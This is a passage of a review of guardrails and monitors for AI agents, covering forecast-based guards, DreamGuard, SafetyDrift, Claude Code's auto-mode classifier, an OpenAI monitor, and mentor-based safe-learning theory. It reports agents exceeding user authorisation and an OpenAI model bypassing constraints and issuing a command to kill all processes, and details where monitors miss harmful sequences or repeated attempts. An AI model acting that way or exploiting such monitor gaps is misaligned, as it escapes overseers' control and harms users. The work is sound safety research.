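Enforced checks raised adherence for all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but two of the agents completed noticeably less work. Optional advice had no consistent effect on adherence.

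The household results were less favourable. Enforced checks raised the share of runs in which the agent completed the task and passed every safety check from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini-3.7-Flash. The share fell for the other three agents, from 23.0% to 22.4% for Qwen3.5-27B, from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash, and from 27.5% to 26.0% for GPT-5.6-Terra.

Some of these differences are probably noise. Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-27B with two other world models on the digital workflows, and they report a separate baseline without predictions for each. Adherence in these baselines ranged from 76.8 to 78.8, even though none of them used a world model.

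GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for advice in the household tasks, but its rate of safe success was 27.5% without predictions and 22.0% when advice was available. Because the agent never received a forecast, the drop must be due to chance or to the mere presence of the advice tool. With enforced checks, only Gemini-3.7-Flash's gain and GLM-5.3-Flash's loss in the household tasks were larger than this drop.

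For Qwen3.5-27B, however, optional advice from each of the three world models lowered adherence on the digital workflows, by 3.4 to 5.9 points. One possible reason is that agents treated a favourable forecast as permission. In one recorded case, an agent prepared a compliance report and requested a forecast from the world model before filing it. The forecast gave a risk of zero, so the agent filed the report unchanged, and the benchmark's evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule.

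Enforced checks can fail too. In a household task, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and advised the agent to switch the strip off first. The agent tried, but the simulation didn't support switching it off, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the world model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

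The checks also increased token use. On the digital workflows, the average task used about 135,000 tokens without predictions, 288,000 with optional advice and 850,000 with enforced checks, which is 6.3 times as many as without predictions. The household tasks used about 3.2 times as many tokens with enforced checks as without predictions.

### Forecasting later actions

In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues gave seven models the history of a recorded run up to a proposed action. The models had to predict whether that action, or a particular later one, would be risky. The test covered up to six actions in the digital workflows and three in the household tasks, counting the proposed action as the first.

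Zhao and colleagues found that models could be quite accurate overall and still miss many of the risks. This can happen because most actions are harmless. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are risky, and a model flags two of those and nothing else. It is right 92% of the time, but its recall, the share of risky actions it catches, is only 20%.

Recall also often fell after the first action, even when accuracy stayed steady. One exception was Qwen-AgentWorld, a model designed to predict how an agent's environment changes, which had fairly stable recall when it judged later actions directly. Neither direct judgement nor step-by-step simulation was consistently better. SafePred therefore saves work by avoiding simulation, but these results don't show that this makes its forecasts more reliable.

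The scores may also understate the models' ability, because forecasts of later actions are graded against what the agent happened to do in one recorded run. Suppose an agent has a draft that contains private data. In half of all runs, it publishes the draft two actions later, and in the other half it removes the data first. A perfect forecaster would put the risk at 50%, but if it must answer yes or no, it will be wrong half the time.

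Timing also affects the score. If a model predicts that the agent will publish the data with its third action and the agent does so with its fourth, the model's score includes one false alarm and one miss, even though the forecast would still have been a useful warning for a guardrail.

A guardrail can find the triggering action only by judging whether the agent could still avoid the harm afterwards, which a single recording doesn't show. To find out, researchers would have to return to the same point many times and try different continuations, including the safest available. The fall in recall shows that models have trouble predicting what an agent will do several actions later, but it is weaker evidence that they can't recognise an action that makes harm unavoidable.

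### Inverted forecasts and a safer but useless agent

To find out whether the content of the forecasts mattered, Zhao and colleagues tampered with them while keeping the checks enforced. For Qwen3.5-27B on the digital workflows, the results included:

| Feedback | Adherence | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
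| Inverted forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of a trial run | 84.7 | 78.3 |

With inverted forecasts, the guard blocked actions that the world model predicted to be safe and allowed those it predicted to be risky, yet adherence was higher than with normal forecasts. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored a perfect 100 on adherence and 4.7 on completion with inverted forecasts. Most actions are harmless, so the guard blocked most of the agent's work. The low completion score suggests that adherence rose because the agent did too little to break many rules.

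Higher adherence therefore does not by itself show that a guardrail's forecasts are correct, because it may come from blocking alone. A fair assessment also has to count the work the agent completes. By that standard, normal forecasts were far better than inverted ones. With normal forecasts, the agent gained 8.3 points of adherence over no prediction and lost only about one point of completion.

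In the test with irrelevant explanations, the agent received unrelated text, such as a remark about the folders in its workspace, but the guard kept the world model's original judgement of whether the action was risky. Qwen3.5-27B broke fewer rules even without a meaningful explanation. The forecasts may still have been necessary, because they determined which actions the guard blocked. The lower completion score suggests that a good explanation mainly helped the agent find an acceptable way to finish its task. Without one, Gemini-3.7-Flash did worse on both rule-breaking and task completion.

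The comparison lacks a guard that blocks actions at random, as often as the normal guard does. If random blocking raised adherence as much as the normal guard and let the agent complete as much work, most of the benefit would come from making the agent reconsider. Otherwise, it would come from the forecasts.

Zhao and colleagues tried replacing the forecast with the action's actual result. Before allowing an action, the guard ran it in a separate copy of the environment and checked the outcome against the safety rules. This raised adherence for Gemini-3.7-Flash from 72.2 with normal forecasts to 82.4. Adherence fell slightly for Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash, and all three agents still had violations.

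Some of these violations may have involved rules that the checks didn't cover. But a trial run of one action shows only its immediate result, so even with a perfect copy of the environment, the guard can predict no further ahead than a one-step blocker. In a trial run of the Python change, the project would start working and the guard would allow the change. The guard would detect the harm only if the copy kept running until something called one of the broken services.

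## Agent actions that are harmful only as a sequence

A guardrail can accurately predict what an action will do and still miss the harm if it doesn't know the past fact that makes the result harmful. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu et al., 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public sharing link. Each operation looks routine, but together they expose confidential data.

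Suppose the agent moves the internal file and renames it "report.pdf". In another run, the agent downloads a brochure the company has already published, saves it in the same folder under the same name, and proposes the same link. A guardrail given only the folder listing and the proposed action has identical inputs in both runs. It must allow both links or block both, so it either exposes the internal file or stops harmless work.

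In symbols, let *R(H,a)* be the risk of action *a* after history *H*. Two histories *H* and *H′* end in the same present view *x*, but *R(H,a)* is high and *R(H′,a)* is close to zero. No function of *x* and *a* alone can give both answers. As with the raft in fog, the check doesn't observe the full state. The remedy is to judge the proposed action together with a summary *m* of the history:

$$m_t = U(m_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad \text{decision}_t = D(m_t, a_t)$$

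Here $o_t$ is the agent's latest observation, *U* updates the summary and *D* makes the decision. The summary is sufficient if any two histories with the same summary carry the same risk for every possible next action. A complete transcript meets this condition, but it grows with every step. In the file example, it would be enough to remember that the file came from an internal location.

A guardrail with that fact can stop the leak at the last step, when the agent proposes the link. But suppose the folder sends its contents to a public website after an hour, and the agent can't remove files from the folder. Moving the file is then the triggering action. To refuse the move, the guardrail needs both a record of where the file came from and a prediction of what will happen to the folder's contents.

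### A summary of three facts

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, use the term safety drift for a run in which every action passes a check of its immediate context but the run as a whole breaks a safety rule. Their summary of the history has three parts:

- the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, on a five-level scale from none to credentials,
- the most powerful kind of tool it has used, from reading files to using the network,
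- whether its actions are reversible.

The first two can only rise. Once the agent has read an internal file, the summary records internal data for the rest of the run, so it distinguishes the two links. But the summary doesn't record which file the agent is sharing. An agent that reads an internal file and later publishes an unrelated brochure gets the same summary as one that publishes the internal file. In a long task, the agent will probably touch something sensitive, and every later use of the network will then look riskier.

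The monitor assigns the summary one of five risk levels and looks up how often past runs at that level reached a violation within a set number of steps. Like ProbGuard, it predicts what the agent usually does. Dhodapkar and Pishori's "points of no return" are therefore levels from which more than 85% of runs reach a violation within five steps, although the agent could still stop.

The data came from 357 runs of a Claude Sonnet agent on 40 simulated office and programming tasks. On 72 test runs, a language model that judged each action separately caught 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe runs. When shown the three most recent actions, it caught 57.9% of the violations, with false alarms on 47.1% of the safe runs. The history-based monitor caught 94.7%, with false alarms on 11.8%.

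The type of task could account for nearly all of that advantage. The agent broke a rule in all 100 runs of communication tasks and in 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the 157 runs of system administration and debugging. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task at the start, regardless of what the agent did, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) over the whole data set and raise false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The monitor uses separate probabilities for each type of task, so its score is weak evidence that tracking the agent's past actions helped.

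### How DreamGuard updates its memory

DreamGuard learns its summary instead of using facts a designer chose. A four-billion-parameter language model, which stays fixed during training, first turns the task instruction, the current observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A much smaller world model then processes these lists. Its design follows DreamerV3, the world model used in the Atari shield that sampled possible futures.

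The memory $h_t$ is a list of 1,024 numbers that summarises the run so far. At each step, DreamGuard does the following:

1. It combines the memory with the current observation to produce $z_t$, a compact description of the present situation.
2. It computes what the memory would become after the proposed action, $h_{t+1} = f(h_t, z_t, a_t)$.
3. From this new memory, it predicts the situation after the action.
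4. Two small networks read the prediction, the action and the task instruction. One estimates the immediate hazard, and the other estimates the "prefix risk", meaning how strongly the run so far points towards harm.

The function *f* is a gated recurrent unit, a standard network that learns which information to keep and which to overwrite. The memory is the same size after five actions as after five thousand, so checks don't get slower as the task goes on, but the memory may lose an important fact.

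Training has two stages. The world model first learns to predict the numerical representation of the next observation. It then learns about risk from runs in which the first hazardous action is marked. For an action *k* steps before that one, the target for the prefix risk is

$$y = e^{-(k-1)/1.5} \quad \text{for } k \le 3$$

and 0 for anything earlier. The targets are 1 for the action just before the hazard, about 0.51 for the one before that, and 0.26 three steps ahead. So DreamGuard has a long memory, but its training rewards only three steps of foresight. If the agent moves the internal file ten steps before creating the link, training treats the move as safe. The memory can still carry the file's origin forward to the step where the agent proposes the link.

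DreamGuard averages the prefix risk over recent steps to avoid reacting to every small fluctuation, then combines this average with the immediate hazard into one score. It blocks the action if the immediate hazard is above one threshold, and puts the action on hold if only the combined score is above its own threshold. It makes either decision before the action takes effect, but doesn't propose a safer alternative.

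### What the benchmarks show

Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on part of the SafetyDrift data, tested it on the rest, and compared it with six other guardrails. Llama Guard 4 is a general content filter. PolicyGuard, GuardAgent and AgentDoG-1.5 mainly judge the current action, while SafePred and TRACES predict consequences or track risk over time.

| Guardrail | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs interrupted | Time per check |
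|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.7% | 77.8% | 0.13 s |
| PolicyGuard | 22.2% | 66.7% | 0.06 s |
| GuardAgent | 88.9% | 66.7% | 6.66 s |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 55.6% | 59.3% | 1.14 s |
| SafePred | 37.0% | 44.4% | 7.69 s |
| TRACES | 96.3% | 33.3% | 0.08 s |
| DreamGuard | 96.3% | 3.7% | 0.03 s |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, so a single run changes a figure by 3.7 points. DreamGuard's advantage in avoiding false alarms is too large to be explained by a chance difference of that size. But four of the six other guardrails interrupted safe runs more often than unsafe ones, which suggests that the benchmark's criteria for harm differ from theirs.

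In one example from the DreamGuard paper, an agent has to replace a vulnerable software package. It reads the project's files and a security report, runs some searches, and then sends a request to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The benchmark marks this request as the first hazardous action, although looking up a package there is a normal part of the task. Most of the labels come from rules about which tool the agent used and how sensitive its files were. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that these rules can't account for an action's content and sometimes overestimate the risk of harmless commands.

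DreamGuard gave no early warning in this example. Its combined score fell to 0.007 just before the request, then jumped to 0.92. Across the benchmark, however, it intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, by an average of 3.63 steps. The training targets are zero more than three steps before a hazardous action, so some of these interventions must have come at steps treated as safe in training. DreamGuard may have detected real early signs of harm, or it may have identified the type of task from the instruction, and task type largely predicts the outcome on this benchmark. A fairer test would compare safe and unsafe runs of the same task.

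Lin and colleagues then applied the same thresholds to three other benchmarks, which mostly contain immediate hazards such as planted instructions and stolen credentials. DreamGuard caught between 74% and 77% of the unsafe runs. It interrupted 9.8% of safe runs on ASSE-Security, 13.6% on Agent Security Bench and 29.4% on AgentDojo.

To measure the value of memory, the researchers tested the guardrail without it on ASSE-Security. The guardrail caught every unsafe run but also interrupted 73.7% of the safe ones. This shows that the complete system works better on that benchmark, but ASSE-Security tests immediate hazards, so the result is weak evidence that the memory connects distant steps. The thresholds came from SafetyDrift, so the version without memory may have been badly calibrated for ASSE-Security.

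In a live test, DreamGuard checked the actions of a GPT-5.1 agent on 100 cases. The outcome was safe in 35 of the 48 dangerous cases, and the agent completed 47 of the 52 harmless tasks. Without a guardrail, those numbers were 9 and 49. The next-best guardrail, TS-Guard, had safe outcomes in 32 dangerous cases and matched DreamGuard on the harmless tasks. No run lasted more than six steps, so the test doesn't measure how DreamGuard performs on long tasks.

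The clearest advantage is speed. A check took 25 milliseconds on average across the four benchmarks, while SafePred took 10.6 seconds. For a task with 1,000 actions, checking would take 25 seconds instead of almost three hours.

### OpenAI's monitor for a long-running model

Companies that deploy agents have begun to monitor sequences of actions too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that the company's existing evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It concluded that checking actions one at a time doesn't reveal what a sequence is leading to.

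Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the model continue if it was a false alarm.

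OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that the ones they missed were all of low severity. It doesn't give a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or the number of replays. The model also may not have attempted the same actions in each replay.

One of the actions the monitor missed was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out, so it did no damage. A low severity rating fits that outcome, but the command could have destroyed work in progress. OpenAI says it has seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since access resumed.

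### What Claude Code's classifier sees

Anthropic has published error rates for a comparable check. Claude Code, its coding agent, originally asked users to approve commands and file changes. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier evaluates an action before it takes effect, using the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which include the commands the agent has run. The classifier isn't given the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous, or the results of the tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

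This record lets the classifier connect the steps of some harmful sequences. If the agent writes a program to a file and runs it later, the classifier is supposed to judge the program's contents when the agent proposes to run it. In the file-sharing example, the classifier would see the commands that found and moved the file. It could recognise the danger if the original path contained the word "internal", but not if the only warning was a confidentiality notice inside the file. Anthropic also accepts that the classifier loses information about where the agent got a name or identifier.

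The classifier has two stages. A fast filter blocks anything suspicious, and a slower stage reconsiders what the filter has flagged:

| Test set | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In the 52 real cases, the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented, for instance because the user had approved a similar action earlier. More history can therefore make a decision worse if the classifier infers too much from it.

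Misses also matter more when an agent keeps trying. Claude Code stops the agent after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of getting through, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of three got through. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a guardrail needs a limit on retries.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports newer tests. In one, 1,053 hired testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual permission requests. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. In a separate test with artificial attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more context. The added context includes whether a code repository has unsaved work that a command could discard, and whether an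 upload's destination is public. These results are encouraging for single dangerous commands, but none measures how often the classifier catches a harmful sequence of ordinary-looking commands.

The record of a run sometimes doesn't show whether a command is harmful, because that depends on what is in the workspace. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command to clean and rebuild a project. The command deletes temporary files in one workspace but source code in another, because the build instructions differ. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in a container, reports the effects to a language model, and restores the previous state if the model rejects the command.

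The researchers tested Caper on pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands, but the program behind the command was harmful in one task and harmless in the other. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless tasks. One of the six systems was auto mode, but it used another company's model as the classifier, so the comparison doesn't measure the error rate of Anthropic's product.

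### Stopping an action and reporting it afterwards

A monitor can prevent an irreversible harm only if it decides before the harmful action takes effect. If it detects a public link an hour after an agent creates it, someone can disable the link but cannot retrieve the copies that strangers have already downloaded.

Claude Code has checks of both kinds. When the main agent hands part of a task to a second agent, the classifier can block the handover. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything that agent did, but can then only attach a warning to the results. Edits to files inside the project skip the classifier because users can review and reverse them through version control.

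OpenAI's monitor can stop whatever the model would have done next, but the company doesn't say whether the monitor reviews each action before it takes effect. If it reviews actions only afterward, it can still prevent a leak by pausing the session after the agent moves the internal file. It would be too late if the link were the first suspicious action.

Reviewing sessions afterward can reveal what a guardrail misses. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 2.4% of those using auto mode and 6.3% of those using manual approval, it found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users had chosen their own modes and tasks, so auto mode's classifier may not explain the whole difference.

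### False alarms over long tasks

False alarms add up over many actions, just as small permitted risks do. At 0.4% per action, and assuming independent errors, the totals are:

| Actions checked | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 500 | 2 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 98% |

With only the first stage of Anthropic's classifier, a harmless task would reach the limit of twenty blocked actions after about 235 checks. With both stages, it would take about 5,000, but the classifier misses more dangerous actions. A single false alarm also does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to continue. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a blocked action, but the figure doesn't show how many of those blocks were correct.

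DreamGuard sets its thresholds by the run instead of the action. Lin and colleagues record the highest score in each of a set of safe runs, then choose a threshold that only a small share of those scores exceed. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. A new safe run that resembles those 99 then has at most about a 5% chance of triggering an alarm over all its steps. Much longer runs don't meet this condition, since each extra step is another chance to exceed the threshold. Unfamiliar tasks also fail to meet it, as the 29.4% on AgentDojo suggests. In the live test, the researchers set the target at 60%, which allows alarms in more than half of the safe runs used for calibration.

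False alarms do more damage when a person has to deal with them. In Anthropic's study, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more permission requests. OpenAI's monitor leaves the final decision to the user, so frequent false alarms could lead users to resume the session without looking. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately conservative and has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions. People seem to look more carefully at less routine requests. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

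## Agents that ask for help when a mistake may be permanent

People who approve dozens of requests soon stop reading them closely, so an agent that depends on a person for its safety should ask rarely. It must then know which actions to ask about. This is hardest for an agent with no model of its surroundings, no records of past failures and no way to undo a mistake, because trying an action to see what happens may itself trigger irreversible harm.

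### Two doors that look alike

Suppose an agent faces two identical doors. One leads to a room that earns it 1 point at every later step, the other to a room that earns it nothing, and neither room has a way out. Following its learning rule, the agent opens the left door with some probability *p*. Before choosing, it sees the same things whether the good room is on the left or the right, so *p* is the same in both cases. The agent enters the bad room with probability 1 − *p* if the good room is on the left, and with probability *p* if it is on the right. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. In that case, the agent's expected loss over *T* steps is at least (*T* − 1)/2 points.

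A better learning rule can't help, because the agent gets the evidence only after the door has closed. In both worlds, an agent that opens neither door avoids the bad room but also gives up the good one.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They explain that most guarantees for learning agents avoid it by assuming the agent can recover from any mistake. Some theories assume that the agent returns to its starting point at regular intervals, or that it can get from any state to any other. Others compare the agent only with what the best policy would earn from the states the agent reaches. An agent in the bad room does perfectly by that measure, because every action there is equally worthless.

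*When to Ask for Help* (2022) drops the assumption that the agent can always get back, but like *Leave no Trace* it relies on a supervisor who can reset the environment. The agent can also ask whether a state is reversible. In the two-door example, the supervisor would have to be able to let the agent out of the bad room.

If nobody can do that, the agent needs information before it chooses. Here, asking one question of someone who knows the doors is enough. Across millions of different situations, the agent also has to decide when to ask.

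### Learning from a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, work out when an agent can stay safe while asking less and less often. At each step *t*, the agent receives an input $x_t$ that describes its situation. It then either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who answers with the action they would take, and the agent takes that one. Let $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ be the chance that the step causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product

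$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

The agent never observes these chances, because one can see whether a catastrophe occurred but not how likely it was. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers.

If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input *x*, the agent's regret is

$$R_T = \log\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \log\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

If the mentor's actions would give a 99% chance of getting through the run and the agent's actions give 98%, the regret is about 0.01. The goal is for total regret to approach zero as *T* grows. Ordinary learning theory only requires the average regret per step to approach zero, and an agent could meet that standard while making 1,000 serious mistakes in a million steps. The designer chooses the agent's settings for a planned length *T*, and a longer run needs more cautious settings, so an agent doesn't become safer just by running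 for longer.

The agent can ask less often only if it can apply an answer about one input to others. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume what they call local generalization: for some constant *L* and any inputs *x* and *x′*,

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The left side measures how much the chance of safety changes when the agent, in situation *x*, reuses the answer it received for *x′*. If ignoring a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is safe, ignoring a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location is probably safe too. If *L* were 0.1 per millimetre, reusing the answer would add at most one percentage point of risk.

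### Why similarity alone is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that this assumption alone doesn't make it safe to ask for help only rarely. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, then in the worst case an agent that asks in a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

The proof spreads the inputs evenly between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky. An answer about one section gives no information about the rest, so the agent has to guess in every section it hasn't asked about. In a run of a million steps with 100 questions, 10,000 sections and *L* = 1, at least 99% of the sections contain no question, so the agent picks the risky action in about half of all steps. Each risky action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but after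 half a million of them the agent has only about a 4 in a million chance of finishing the run without a permanent mistake.

The mentor's behaviour also has to follow a fairly simple pattern. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and a program must be able to learn that class when no mistake is catastrophic. Formally, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with inputs that aren't too concentrated in one place. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary combinations of answers the class can produce. For example, the class of rules "treat every spot above a certain size" has a finite VC dimension but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can keep presenting spots right beside the unknown cutoff.

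### How the agent decides when to ask

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. At random moments it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of every policy that would have chosen differently. For each new input it picks a policy, favouring those with high weights, and checks whether the mentor has already chosen that policy's action for a sufficiently similar input. If not, it asks the mentor.

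On the raft, suppose the mentor has paddled forward in cells 0 and 1 but would hold still in cell 2. The agent is in cell 2, and its chosen policy proposes paddling forward. The nearest cell where the mentor did that is cell 1, one cell away. If the agent reuses the mentor's answers only within half a cell, it will ask for help, and the answer will keep it out of the current. If it reuses answers from a whole cell away, it will paddle forward and go over the waterfall.

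The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the risk that each mistake adds. The theorem shows that, as *T* grows, the agent can make both the product of these two limits and the share of steps on which it asks for help shrink to zero. Both shrink more slowly as *n*, the number of measurements that describe an input, increases. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on regret falls as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the bound on the share of questions as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. At these rates, an agent running for a million steps could ask for help on 10% of them if each input is a single number, and on 72% if each input is ten numbers.

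### Whether the per-step chance includes delayed harm

If the catastrophe is defined as the raft's fall itself, moving from cell 2 to cell 3 has no chance of causing a catastrophe at that step. In cell 5, every action leads over the waterfall, including the mentor's. Regret compares the agent's actions with the mentor's on the inputs the agent met, so it doesn't account for the fact that the mentor would never have been in cell 5.

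The theorem excludes this case by requiring the mentor's chance of safety to stay above zero at every step. But if an overhanging branch saved the raft 1% of the time regardless of what the agent did, the agent would almost certainly go over and still have no regret.

The guarantee covers delayed harm if entering a dead-end state counts as the catastrophe, which fits the paper's definition of a catastrophe as irreparable harm. The move into cell 3 then has zero chance of being safe, whatever happens afterward. Nobody has to calculate these chances, since the agent never uses them. But the mentor has to avoid the triggering action, and local generalization has to hold for dead-ends too.

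A sharp point of no return can break that assumption. Suppose the current starts at an exact line and the mentor paddles right up to it. The same stroke is then safe on one side and fatal a centimetre further on, so no value of *L* is large enough. If the mentor always stops a distance *m* short of the line, the assumption holds again with *L* = 1/*m*, because the mentor gave any answer that would be fatal beyond the line from at least *m* away.

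Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar problem with X-rays, where the risk might jump for spots over 3 mm. They argue that a better description of the inputs would treat spots on either side of the jump as dissimilar. They also argue that the agent doesn't need the description itself, only how far a new input is from earlier ones. But whoever supplies those distances would have to know roughly where the risk jumps.

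### Comparing the agent's whole run with the mentor's

The 2024 paper leaves open whether an agent can also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor when some moves are irreversible. The follow-up, which introduced the Heaven or Hell example, proves that it can. Regret now compares two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the mentor and one by the agent:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s^m_t,\pi^m(s^m_t)) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

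Here $s^m_t$ is the mentor's state at step *t*, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the agent's state and action, and *r* is the reward, between 0 and 1. If the mentor opens the good door and the agent opens the bad one, the regret is *T* − 1. On the raft, the agent's regret includes all the reward the mentor goes on to earn in calm water. Regret now counts delayed losses, as long as the harm occurs before the run ends.

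The agent still doesn't look ahead. It uses the same algorithm, but the similarity assumption now applies to transitions, so reusing the mentor's answer from a nearby state changes the probabilities of the next state only slightly. An agent that follows the mentor closely enough at every step will therefore reach the same states with nearly the same probabilities. If its deviations add up to at most 1% over the whole run, its expected loss is at most about 1% of the largest reward it could earn, whether a wrong step causes harm immediately or a thousand steps later.

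A shield would have to look four steps ahead to save the raft, while this agent doesn't have to look ahead at all because it copies a mentor who stops in time. If the mentor doesn't know about the waterfall and paddles over it, the agent can do the same and still have zero regret.

The number of questions is again a problem. The share of steps in which the guarantee allows a question shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, once more leaving out constants:

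| Measurements per state | Share of steps with a question, in a run of a million | Length of run at which the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 steps |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million steps |
| 5 | 32% | 10<sup>12</sup> steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10<sup>22</sup> steps |

At one step per second, the last run would take about 300 trillion years. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when states have many measurements. These are worst-case limits, so an agent in a more orderly environment might ask far less. Plaut and colleagues also suggest giving the agent a set of recorded decisions at the start, so it doesn't have to learn everything by asking.

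They describe the algorithm as not ready for practical use. It needs a lot of computation and a perfect measure of how similar two states are, which amounts to perfect detection of unfamiliar situations. Like other checks on single steps, it also has to observe the full state.

### Delegative reinforcement learning

Both guarantees only ensure that the agent will do about as well as its mentor. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has studied agents that can do better than the person advising them, using an approach she calls delegative reinforcement learning. At any step, the agent may delegate, which means letting an adviser act in its place. A trap is a loss of long-term value that the agent can never make up.

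The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about its surroundings, one of which must be true. It picks one at random according to their current probabilities, follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. When it can't establish that the plan's next action is safe, it delegates to an adviser, watches what the adviser does, and updates the probabilities.

The adviser must never take an action that loses long-term value, and must take the best action with at least some minimum probability. Suppose an adviser wanders at random through ten harmless corridors and never enters an eleventh, which contains a trap. The agent can learn from the adviser that the ten corridors are safe and then keep using the one with the highest reward, even if the adviser doesn't know which one that is.

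Plaut and colleagues point out that a 2019 paper by Kosoy assumes a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one. Her result also needs a finite set of hypotheses to keep the probability calculations manageable. Their own agent can keep meeting new states forever, but it has no guarantee of doing better than its mentor.

### When a catastrophe is already on its way

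Kosoy herself objects that the ban on losing long-term value can be too strict for the adviser. Suppose a dam has a crack and a 1-in-1,000 chance of bursting each day until someone repairs it. Any day not spent on the best repair loses long-term value, even a day spent reading the manual. Only an adviser who already knows the best repair and starts it immediately meets the condition, and such an adviser has little need for the agent.

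Her solution is to distinguish dangerous states, where the catastrophe is still impending, from safe ones, where someone has averted it. In safe states the original condition still applies. In dangerous states the adviser may lose long-term value, but only at a small rate δ per step. Under these weaker conditions, and in the cases of most interest, the agent's expected loss compared with the best policy is at most of the order of

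$$\frac{\delta\,\bar\tau^{1/4}}{\alpha^{3/4}}$$

where $\bar\tau$ is the expected time the best policy needs to avert the catastrophe, and 1/α is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent.

In Kosoy's example, the agent is in effect entering a code of *n* binary digits to prevent a disaster. The disaster has about a 1/*n*<sup>5</sup> chance of striking at each step, and confirming a wrong code causes it immediately. The adviser types and deletes digits at random, but recognises the right code and almost never confirms a wrong one. With 50 digits, the adviser alone would need around 10<sup>15</sup> steps, so the disaster would almost certainly strike first. The agent has a short list of possible codes, so it can type one in and let the adviser decide whether to confirm it. Each attempt takes about 50 steps.

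As *n* grows, the agent's chance of disaster approaches zero, while the chance for the adviser acting alone approaches 1. But the bound on the agent's chance shrinks slowly, as $n^{-1/4}$. Leaving out constants, the bound is 38% for a 50-digit code and doesn't reach 1% until the code has 100 million digits. With 50 digits, an agent that knew the right code from the start would have about a 1 in 6 million chance of disaster. The theorem therefore shows that an agent can succeed where its adviser would fail, but it gives little assurance about any particular case of realistic size.

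### A judge who cannot recognise the harm

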